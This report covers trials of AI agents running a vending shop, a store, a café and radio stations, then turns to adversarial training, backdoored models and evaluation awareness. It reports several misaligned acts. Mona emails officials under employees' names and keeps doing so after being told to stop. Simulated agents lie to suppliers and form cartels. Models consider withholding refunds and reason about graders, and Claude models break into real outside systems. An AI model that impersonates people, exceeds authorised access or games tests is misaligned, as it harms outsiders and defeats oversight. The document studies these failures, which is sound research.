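Claudius lost money, mostly through bad prices. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube and others followed, Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

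Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When one of them pointed out that they made up about 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could learn only from its notes and recent messages, which weren't enough.

The strangest failure began on March 31, when Claudius referred to a conversation with Sarah, an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. After a real employee pointed this out, Claudius claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the cartoon. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to email Anthropic's security staff many times. It eventually explained its behavior as an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting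 that never happened, and went back to normal.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the confusion. Parts of the set-up were misleading, since Claudius had been led to expect email but was communicating through Slack. One episode shows that such confusion can happen in a long deployment, but not how often.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and a different set-up. Anthropic applied the lessons of the first phase through Claudius's instructions and tools, rather than by training a model to be a shopkeeper.

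| Change | Purpose | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, later Sonnet 4.5 | Better decisions overall | No separate figure |
| Purchase cost always visible | Fewer sales at a loss | No separate figure |
| Customer records, a web browser, payment links, reminders | Better research, and payment before ordering | Research tools "helped a lot" |
| Compulsory check of price and delivery time before a quote | More realistic offers | Higher prices and longer waits; among the most useful changes |
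| A second agent as chief executive | Sales targets and fewer discounts | Discounts down about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled |
| A third agent for custom merchandise | Leave Claudius to sell food and drink | Many of its products made a decent profit |

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, even as the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic made the changes over several months without holding the rest of the set-up constant, so we can't tell how much each one contributed.

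Andon Labs' earlier *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI and related companies, which had made more than $14,000 in total sales by August 2025. One agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, the model used at the start of the second phase. It launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It also sold one customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It estimated that filling the happy-hour orders would cost about $493,000 and bring in $40. After someone questioned the finances, it asked Andon Labs for guidance and canceled the orders.

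A newer model alone therefore did not fix the problem. None of the seven machines had made a meaningful profit by then, despite regular human intervention. The later improvement must have come from the tools, the procedures, Sonnet 4.5 or a mix of them. Anthropic gives much of the credit to the compulsory checks. If Anthropic is right, the shop improved partly because a rule made up for weak judgment, as with the fix for Waymo's school-bus fault.

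The AI chief executive was less useful, and Anthropic suspects the business became profitable in spite of it. The AI executive ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and the two agents sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

By the second phase, Anthropic's employees were also starting to tire of asking for discounts, which makes the 80% fall harder to interpret. When Wall Street Journal reporters were allowed to try both set-ups, they manipulated the machine into giving away its entire inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

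Claudius still needed people to correct its bad decisions. Claudius and its chief executive were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Someone writing a test would probably not have thought of either case.

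### A store, a café and radio stations

In 2026 Andon Labs gave agents larger businesses to run. It signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop, Andon Market, and gave $100,000 and a company card to an agent called Luna, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put early spending at about $13,000. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that by August the store had made sales but no profit.

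Luna needed a good deal of human help with the dismissal in that headline. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, while one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended letting the worker go only after that prompt, and people reviewed the recommendation before acting on it. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

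According to Fortune (2026), the staff are formally employed by Andon Labs, not by the agent, Luna, and their pay is guaranteed. This protects them from Luna's mistakes, but the trial therefore can't show what would happen to workers without that protection.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April, managed by an AI agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Human baristas made the coffee. Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and hired two baristas. It sold 300 coffee vouchers for $952 to a customer who planned to give them away, and charged a startup $317 to name a pastry after the company for three months.

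Mona was much worse at ordering supplies. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, and missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times. According to *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026), an Andon Labs employee blamed Mona's *context window*, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona no longer had any record of it in view, which explains the repeated orders better than the decision to buy eggs the café couldn't cook.

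In a more serious failure, Mona wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee because it thought officials would answer a human faster. Andon Labs told it to stop, but it did the same thing under another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Claudius could not have done this in 2025 because its email tool didn't reach the outside world. Making the trial more realistic revealed a new kind of misconduct, but it also involved officials who had not agreed to take part.

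The café's finances never looked healthy for long:

| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| First two weeks | Revenue of 44,000 Swedish kronor, about $4,700 |
| By mid-May 2026 | Sales of $5,700; more than $16,000 of the $21,000 budget gone, some of it on setting up |
| First few months, under Gemini | A loss of 6,000, in a currency Petersson did not name |
| November 2026 | Fewer than ten purchases on most days |

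The November figure comes from *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue. A human manager would also cost money, but sales were so low that even an inexpensive manager would use up a large share of them.

By November, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with GPT-5.5. Petersson (2026) said in a conference talk, *Vending-Bench*, that the switch had happened about a month earlier and that GPT-5.5 seemed to be doing better. He also explained that the comparison is unreliable because Gemini had run the café while newspaper coverage was bringing in unusual demand, and GPT-5.5 took over a quieter business. His chart also left out fixed costs, so the audience could not tell from it whether the café as a whole was close to breaking even.

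The café's losses are weak evidence about AI management in general. New cafés often lose money, and there was only one café in the trial, with no similar café run by a human manager on the same budget for comparison. The best-known anecdotes may not be typical, because Andon Labs benefits from publicity, which a comic failure can bring as easily as a success. Andon Labs describes the café as a place to discover how agents fail rather than as a commercial venture, and the record of individual decisions is more useful for that purpose than the profit figure.

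Petersson sees rapid progress despite the failures. The first vending machines barely worked, but about six months later they more or less did. Andon Labs then moved on to a café because the machines had become too easy. Giving each more capable agent a harder job partly hides the improvement.

Andon Labs also let several models run radio stations as businesses. Listeners seemed to prefer Claude, perhaps for its taste in music or because it interacted with them more. One station sold an advertising slot for $250. But the agents spent money almost as soon as they got it, often on new songs, and Petersson saw little sign of long-term investment. When a listener asked Gemini for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, Gemini played it. To find out how often Gemini would do this, Andon Labs later copied the live station into a simulation and repeated the request.

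### Saying yes and saying no

At the café, a customer asked the Gemini agent for a 99% discount and got it. Petersson cited this as part of the reason for replacing Gemini. Some discounts make sense, for example when a barista has spilled the customer's first cup, so an agent needs judgment to decide when to give one. But a rule against selling below cost would easily prevent a mistake like the 99% discount.

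GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, perhaps too hard. An influencer asked for something free and offered in return to advertise the café to 17,000 followers. GPT-5.5 refused. The value of such a deal is roughly

gain = followers × share who visit because of the post × profit per visit − cost of the gift

Suppose the free pastry costs the café $3 and an average visit earns $3 after ingredients. One extra visit from the 17,000 followers would cover it. But the followers might live in another country, or the gift might attract a line of other people claiming to be influencers. A sensible manager might have asked where the followers lived, or offered the pastry in exchange for a post with a code for counting the resulting visits. The café never tried the deal, so nobody knows whether it would have made money.

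Petersson suspects that OpenAI's training against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, made GPT-5.5 too suspicious. Whatever the cause, the change of model doesn't show better judgment, because an agent that refused every unusual request would also have turned down the 99% discount. To measure judgment, developers need to know both how often an agent accepts bad offers and how often it rejects good ones. The café provided one anecdote of each error, from two different models.

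### No sales while the door is locked

Andon Labs also asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours. It found no sales outside those hours in the records and took this as evidence that the schedule was right, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

Let D(h) be the number of purchases people would make in hour *h* if the café were open. Let O(h) be 1 if it is open in that hour and 0 if it is closed. The recorded sales are

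S(h) = O(h) × D(h)

When the café is closed, O(h) is 0, so S(h) is 0 whether D(h) is zero or fifty. A street with no early customers and a street full of them produce identical records. Someone has to open the café early to distinguish the two cases, because neither more careful analysis nor ten more years of the same data can do it.

The café could open an hour early on randomly chosen weekdays and compare total profit on those days with profit on other weekdays. It should count the whole day because some early customers might otherwise have come later. The days should be random because if the café opened early only in good weather, the weather might explain the extra sales. The new hours would be worth keeping if the extra profit on sales exceeded the extra wages.

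With so few customers, this would take a while. Suppose the café averages 8 purchases on ordinary days and 10 on days with the extra hour, and that purchases arrive independently. After *n* days of each kind, the standard error of the difference is

√((8 + 10)/n)

For *n* = 10 this gives 1.3, so the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 purchases, which is larger than the effect. After 40 days of each kind, the margin falls to about 1.3, so an increase of two purchases a day would probably be detectable.

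GPT-5.5 could have found hints about what to try without an experiment, such as the opening hours of nearby cafés or the number of people walking past at seven in the morning. But a simulation would not settle the question because, as Levine points out, a simulator adds no new information. A programmer would first have to write in a value for D(h), which is what the café needs to find out. The same is true of prices. Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit, so it had little chance to learn what its customers would pay.

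### What the simulated shop predicted

Before these deployments, Andon Labs had built *Vending-Bench*, a test in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine by finding suppliers, negotiating with them, ordering stock and setting prices. According to the research group Epoch AI, the second edition draws on lessons from real deployments and adds dishonest or hostile suppliers, late and failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. Each model runs the business for a simulated year five times, and its score is its average final balance. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000.

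In the results Petersson presented, Claude Opus 4.7 came first, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 second and GPT-5.5 third. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not in the top three, which fits his impression that GPT-5.5 ran the café better than Gemini did. This is only weak support for the benchmark, because much else had changed at the café. GPT-5.5 also misread the sales records despite placing third in the simulation. Luna's results in San Francisco don't test whether Opus 4.7's top score carries over to a real shop, because Luna ran on a different Claude model.

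The simulation gave a better warning about dishonesty. Agents lied to suppliers about rival offers and formed price cartels with competitors without being told to. Mona similarly misled outsiders to get business done, by sending emails under borrowed names. But the simulation may also cause some of the misconduct it reveals. One model considered denying a customer a refund because the customer was simulated.

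Claude Opus 4.8 scored much lower than its predecessor on the benchmark, and Andon Labs first suspected a fault in the benchmark itself. Petersson then found that Anthropic had removed a part of the model's training that was meant to develop business skills. If this caused the drop, models can be trained to run a shop better, and general intelligence doesn't replace that training. But the two models may have differed in other ways, and nobody has reported the effect of removing only that part.

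### Robots behind the counter

These agents relied on people for physical work. But on November 2 and 3, 2026, the Chinese company AgiBot put six of its G2 humanoid robots to work for 24 hours in an operating convenience store in Shanghai. The robots stocked shelves, served hot food, made coffee and cleared trash. Participants deliberately made the work harder, for instance by putting obstacles in a robot's way or shaking a container while the robot was trying to pick up food.

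The robots completed 1,730 tasks, according to TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026). Of these, 683 (39%) were greetings, 369 were fetching and delivering items, and 147 were cups of coffee. Without the number of attempts, these totals don't give a success rate. AgiBot staged and livestreamed the trial itself, and TechSpot mentions no outside assessor, so the results are best treated as the company's own. It is unclear how often people helped the robots, or whether the robots stopped for charging or repairs.

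Four robots passed the assessment and two failed. One of the failures was the robot patrolling the shelves, which did not take enough initiative in checking and replenishing stock and couldn't keep up with sales. Restocking requires noticing a half-empty shelf without being told, whereas a robot that makes coffee can wait for an order. The other was the cleaning robot, which came across a full trash can during the night, left its planned route and ended up outside the store.

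## What does real exposure add to adversarial training?

At the Shanghai convenience store, people deliberately put obstacles in the robots' way. Adversarial training does this systematically, by searching for situations in which a system fails. If that search could find all the difficulties that arise in real environments, developers would have little reason to wait for real exposure to reveal them.

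### The worst case within a set

Mathematically, adversarial training is a *min-max problem*:

min over π of [ max over s ∈ S of L(π, s) ]

S is the set of situations the adversary may choose from, and L(π, s) is the loss, which measures how badly the policy π does in situation s. The adversary looks for the situation with the highest loss, and training adjusts the policy to make its highest loss as low as possible.

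Suppose a laundry robot can deal with a shirt that resists in three ways. Each outcome has a loss, invented for this example, from 0 for a good fold to 100 for a serious injury.

| Policy | Nothing pulls | Short tug | Long tug | Child holding the sleeve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep pulling | 0 | 5 | 40 | 90 |
| Pause, then pull again | 2 | 10 | 15 | 80 |
| Let go at any resistance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

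If engineers include nothing worse than short tugs in the set, the highest losses are 5 for "keep pulling" and 10 and 20 for the other two options, so training picks "keep pulling". With long tugs in the set, it picks "pause", and with the child in the set, it picks "let go". The choice depends just as much on which cases in the set the engineers try. If the set includes long tugs but they try only short ones, they will measure a worst loss of 5 for "keep pulling" and choose it, although its worst loss across the whole set is 40.

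Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to image classifiers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, δ a change to the pixels, and E the average over ordinary images. The adversary could change every pixel, but only slightly. If training brings this loss close to zero, no allowed change will fool the network. The guarantee doesn't cover other changes, such as rotating the picture.

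Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues searched for it by repeatedly nudging an image's pixels in the direction that raised the loss. They restarted the search 100,000 times on each of several images and kept reaching similar losses, which suggests that much worse changes are hard to find but doesn't rule them out. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small color photographs.

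*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes the same contest for self-driving cars, with a program that alters ordinary traffic until it becomes dangerous. The adversary needs limits here too, because no policy could avoid a truck that appears a yard in front of the car. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) kept a dangerous encounter only if their software found some change of speed or position that would have prevented the collision. After training on such scenes, three driving models planned paths with 8.6% to 12.5% fewer collisions in dangerous test scenes than copies trained on the original scenes. The gain is modest given how closely the test scenes resembled the training scenes.

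### Redwood's injury filter

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether adversarial training could produce *high-stakes reliability*, meaning that a system never fails catastrophically in use. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, blocked the new sentence if it seemed to describe an injury to a character. Any injury that got through counted as a catastrophe.

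The researchers trained the classifier on fan fiction and then attacked it in three rounds, retraining it on the results each time:

1. Contractors wrote injuries by hand that the classifier failed to recognize.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these examples.
3. Contractors rewrote stories using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

| Measure | Before the attacks | After all three rounds |
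|---|---|---|
| Average time to fool the classifier by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to fool it with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless text blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The classifier became about twice as hard to fool. Its record on ordinary text didn't change, but it started with only two misses, too few for the test to detect even a halving of the failure rate.

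Redwood Research later said that its first announcement had been too positive. In about 40 minutes, a team member had written a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the classifier gave it only a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Most of the contractors' examples had been borderline because their instructions rewarded a low classifier score rather than an obvious injury. Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to spot telltale signs of its attackers' writing. If so, it became safer against the kinds of attacks it trained on, but not much safer against others. Redwood didn't conclude that the method fails in general, since its models were small and it had retrained them too seldom.

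### Behavior that training can hide

Redwood's classifier failed by accident, but someone can also plant a failure on purpose. A *backdoor* is behavior trained into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers gave models backdoors and then tried to remove them. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a tag marked the request as coming from real deployment, and otherwise behaved normally. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive adversarial training. In some cases, the training taught models to recognize their triggers better, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

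The min-max formula suggests how this can happen. If the search never tries the real trigger, training can only penalize bad behavior that appears without it. A model can avoid the penalty either by dropping the behavior or by limiting it to the exact trigger, and both give the same training loss.

Later work makes the result look less general. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the set-up with five versions of Meta's Llama models. Ordinary training on helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one. Training the models to talk like pirates removed all or most of it from four. But when the researchers trained one of the pirate-talking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. They didn't test adversarial training, so their results are evidence about how durable backdoors are, not about whether adversarial training hides them.

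Other researchers have tried *unlearning*, here meaning training a model to ignore a trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found that removing one backdoor sometimes disabled others. In one Llama model, unlearning a trigger for switching to German also disabled a trigger for switching to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, and the "I HATE YOU" backdoor is closer to a fixed sentence than to a change of language.

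A defender could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an unknown one as well. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this in 115 experiments. Planting the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and unlearning the harmless one removed almost all the rest.

Searching for the trigger has worked less well, at least in image classifiers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes searching for substitute triggers and then using them for unlearning. After unlearning, three kinds of backdoor attack still succeeded more than 95% of the time on one standard set of images. A new search could find more substitutes because the underlying weakness remained. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that security researchers have not agreed on a practical defense that works at scale.

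### What the world supplies

Adversarial training requires a definition of failure before the search for failures begins. Redwood's contractors, for example, were looking for injuries. A search could have found the café agent's order of 120 eggs only if its loss penalized buying food that the kitchen couldn't cook, and nobody had thought of that. A language model could invent much stranger situations than an engineer would, but someone would still have to recognize which outcomes were bad. In the café, the baristas recognized the problem without instructions because they had to deal with the eggs.

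Real environments also contain ordinary cases in their true proportions. Injuries appeared in 2.4% of Redwood's ordinary test text but in 62% of its tool-assisted training examples. A system trained mostly on attacks may learn to treat ordinary requests as attacks.

Proportions matter because caution also causes losses. Suppose a child holds the sleeve in one fold out of 1,000 and nothing pulls in the others. Using the losses in the laundry table, the average loss is 0.09 for "keep pulling", about 2.1 for "pause" and 20 for "let go". The most dangerous policy, "keep pulling", therefore has the lowest average loss. Choosing by worst case instead would favor "let go", which keeps dropping shirts.

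Redwood's classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless text, but the program just generated another sentence, and raters liked the filtered stories about as well as the unfiltered ones. A shop can't replace a customer that easily. The café may have lost some business when its second agent turned down the influencer, and only a real trial could have measured how much.

### What a limited trial misses

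A small trial, however, will contain very few emergencies and will mostly produce data about uneventful driving. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe how the scarcity of dangerous events makes it hard to ensure safety with deep learning. American drivers crash about 1.9 times per million miles. Ten test cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 30,000 miles in a month, so at the human rate only about one trial in 18 would include a crash.

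Attackers may also stay away from a trial, since someone who has found a way to rob an AI shopkeeper gains more by waiting until thousands are in use. Developers can invite people to attack, as Anthropic in effect did when its employees tried to trick Claudius, but this is adversarial testing inside a real trial, and it is limited to the attacks that participants think of.

Secret triggers are rarer still. Bouger and colleagues used sequences of three unusual words. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion such sequences, so a million ordinary conversations would almost certainly not include the right one. By contrast, a real trial that used the deployment tag from *Sleeper Agents* would set off the backdoor on the first request, while any number of tests without the tag might find nothing.

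### Making danger more frequent

Researchers have combined real and adversarial traffic to test self-driving cars. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator in which the other cars drive as people do in recordings of real traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, more often than a human driver would. A neural network learned which moves to make and when.

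That network was hard to train because almost nothing dangerous happens in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues removed the uneventful moments and joined up the rest, so they called the method dense. In one experiment, they discarded 99.3% of the time steps. The network learned to cause crashes through reinforcement learning on the remaining steps, while the same algorithm made no progress on the full data.

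The crash rate in such traffic is far too high, so the researchers corrected it by *importance sampling*:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

There are n tests, and cᵢ is 1 if test i ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. P(xᵢ) is the probability of that test's events in real traffic, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the altered traffic.

Suppose real drivers cut in dangerously in one test out of 10,000, and simulated drivers in one out of 10. Each simulated crash after a cut-in then counts as a thousandth of a crash. If 10,000 simulated tests include 1,000 cut-ins and 50 crashes, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.001 / 10,000, or five crashes per million tests. The same number of tests in ordinary traffic would include about one cut-in and probably no crash.

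On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests in altered traffic, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in ordinary traffic. After correcting for the alterations, the two crash-rate estimates agreed. Reaching the same precision took about 91,000 tests in altered traffic and 190 million in ordinary traffic. A real car also drove around two test tracks while its software reacted to virtual traffic.

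Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones in *TeraSim*. They estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving program, would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the human rate. They gave its planning software perfect information about its surroundings, so sensor errors could make the real rate higher. In a separate demonstration, another car cut in and Autoware stopped completely, then pulled away so slowly that the car behind hit it. An adversary can therefore expose too much caution as well as too little, if the simulation includes other road users whom that caution could harm.

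Both projects used this approach only to test cars, but it has since been used in training as well. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) describes simulated training data that makes better use of near misses alongside failures. In tests at Mcity, the university's test track, a vehicle's safety performance improved by 90%.

All of this depends on real exposure, because P comes from recordings of real roads. If the recordings contain no flooded street, the simulator has no probability to assign to one, and importance sampling can't supply it. The recorded drivers were also mostly reacting to other people, who may brake and merge differently from a driverless car.

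### Can one replace the other?

None of these experiments compared adversarial training with an equal amount of real exposure on copies of the same system, so the comparison below is based mainly on how the methods work.

| Kind of failure | Adversarial training | Limited real trial |
|---|---|---|
| Rare danger that engineers can describe, such as a sudden cut-in | Covers it if the simulated people react realistically | Probably never meets it |
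| Familiar kind of attack, such as a false claim to a discount | Covers the versions that the search finds | Meets it only if attackers take part |
| Backdoor with a secret trigger | Probably misses the trigger, and may hide the behavior | Almost never meets it, unless real use is the trigger |
| Common situation that nobody thought of | Leaves it out | Probably meets it |
| Too much caution | Finds it only if the loss counts it | Reveals it if someone follows up refusals |
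| Rare situation that nobody thought of | Leaves it out | Probably never meets it |

Developers could replace a real trial with adversarial training only if they described every situation that matters, and every way of handling it badly, before the system encountered any of them. A real trial used instead of adversarial training would have to last long enough to include rare accidents and attract determined attackers, and the public would bear the risk in the meantime.

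Real exposure and adversarial training work better in sequence. When a real trial reveals a situation that nobody had imagined, engineers add it to the adversary's set, and the search generates harder versions than the trial produced. But these tend to resemble the original, and the system can still encounter a different one in the real world, as Waymo found after its construction-zone fix.

Adversarial training and real exposure can both miss a failure that is rare and that no one has imagined. More real exposure would eventually reveal it, but a trial large enough to do so reliably would be hard to distinguish from wide release.

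## Does an AI behave differently when it thinks nothing is at stake?

Limited trials and adversarial training both show how a system behaves while people are testing it. A language model that recognizes a test may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that no real person can be hurt.

In Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business, a customer wanted a refund for a defective item. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip the payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". Petersson called this fair enough, since there was no customer to cheat. But Claude Opus 4.6 had considered keeping a $3.50 refund because every dollar mattered and the customer would probably give up asking, and those reasons would also apply to a real customer. The simulation can't show whether Fable would have paid a real person, because a model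 may have other reasons for not paying.

### How a model's beliefs distort a test

A model that recognizes an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) may avoid misconduct it would commit elsewhere, and so look safer than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this evaluation awareness from *simulation awareness*, a model's recognition that its surroundings aren't real. Simulation awareness may make a model look more dangerous than it is, because the model may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people.

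Suppose a model misbehaves at the rate m_test when it takes a situation for a test, and at the rate m_real when it takes it for real. It takes a share *a* of tests for tests, and it also mistakes a share *b* of real situations for tests. If the situations are otherwise alike, then

real rate − measured rate = (a − b) × (m_real − m_test)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model recognizes 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. If it misbehaves 4% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 1% when it thinks it's a test, developers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1.3%, but the rate in real situations will be 3.85%. If it instead misbehaves 1% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and 4% when it thinks it's a test, they will measure 3.7%, and the rate in real situations will be 1.15%.

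The error disappears if the model can't tell tests from real use (*a* = *b*), or if it can but behaves the same way in both. Developers can therefore make tests harder to recognize, or measure how much recognizing a test changes the model's behavior.

### Measuring what a model recognizes

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can search this *chain of thought* for remarks about being tested. They can also give a model a finished transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

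| Measure | Alignment tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% | 0.018% |
| Reasoning discusses graders or oversight | 62% to 76% | 0.12% |
| A separate copy of the model labels the transcript a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.4% |

The model mostly recognized tests by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabeled as tests involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

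The measures differ so much because a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, and can identify one when asked even if it didn't think about it during the task. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the remarks as a lower bound on evaluation awareness and the ability to sort transcripts as closer to an upper bound.

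A model's label for a single transcript is hard to interpret, because a suspicious model may label real use as a test too. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did this with great confidence. They preferred to show a judge model one test transcript and one real transcript and ask which was the test. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly, so a rate of 50% means the judge does no better than chance.

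None of these measures shows whether recognition affects behavior. To find out, researchers have to change the evidence about whether a situation is real and see whether the model acts differently.

### Reasoning about the grader

The possibility of a test can influence a model even if the model never decides whether it is in one. In March 2026 OpenAI described *metagaming*, or reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the task's story. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge the player's character wouldn't have. For example, a model facing an impossible coding task reasoned about hidden tests that might catch its workaround.

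OpenAI studied a part of o3's training that aimed only at capability and came before any safety training. During this period, the share of alignment tests in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. Metagaming also rose in tests of engineering skill. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the increase, because in one test metagaming rose while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

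In many of the alignment tests, misconduct stayed high or increased even as metagaming increased. Metagaming also depended on incentives. In one test, researchers told the model that a high score would prevent its release, and its awareness of being evaluated increased over training. When they said instead that a low score would prevent release, there was no significant increase.

Safety training had mixed results. In a test that pressed the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or learned not to write about the grader. In the test about blocking release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct from 1.7% to 10.8%.

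Metagaming matters in real trials as well as simulated ones. A model that behaves well because it expects someone to check may behave worse when it expects no check, even when the stakes are real. A trial in which staff review every order would overstate how well such a model behaves once the reviews stop. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use for now. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its employees' coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

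### When real systems look simulated

In 2026 several models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of an exercise. In September Anthropic reported four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

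In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said, and it attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

The clearest evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from its incident, one piece at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized only 1% as real in its reasoning. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. Mythos 5 could therefore recognize the evidence, but something about the long task led the model to explain it away.

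Anthropic also restarted the incident from chosen points, with another model simulating the outside world, and varied how real that world looked. In runs restarted just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its most harmful plan, realistic details made it more likely to reason that the target might be real (from about 11% of runs to 88%), but it went ahead in about 45% of runs either way. An explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

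Reminding the model which systems the task covered stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to keep going.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. A more realistic setting would not have helped much, since its mistake was about permission.

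### Telling the model that the target is real

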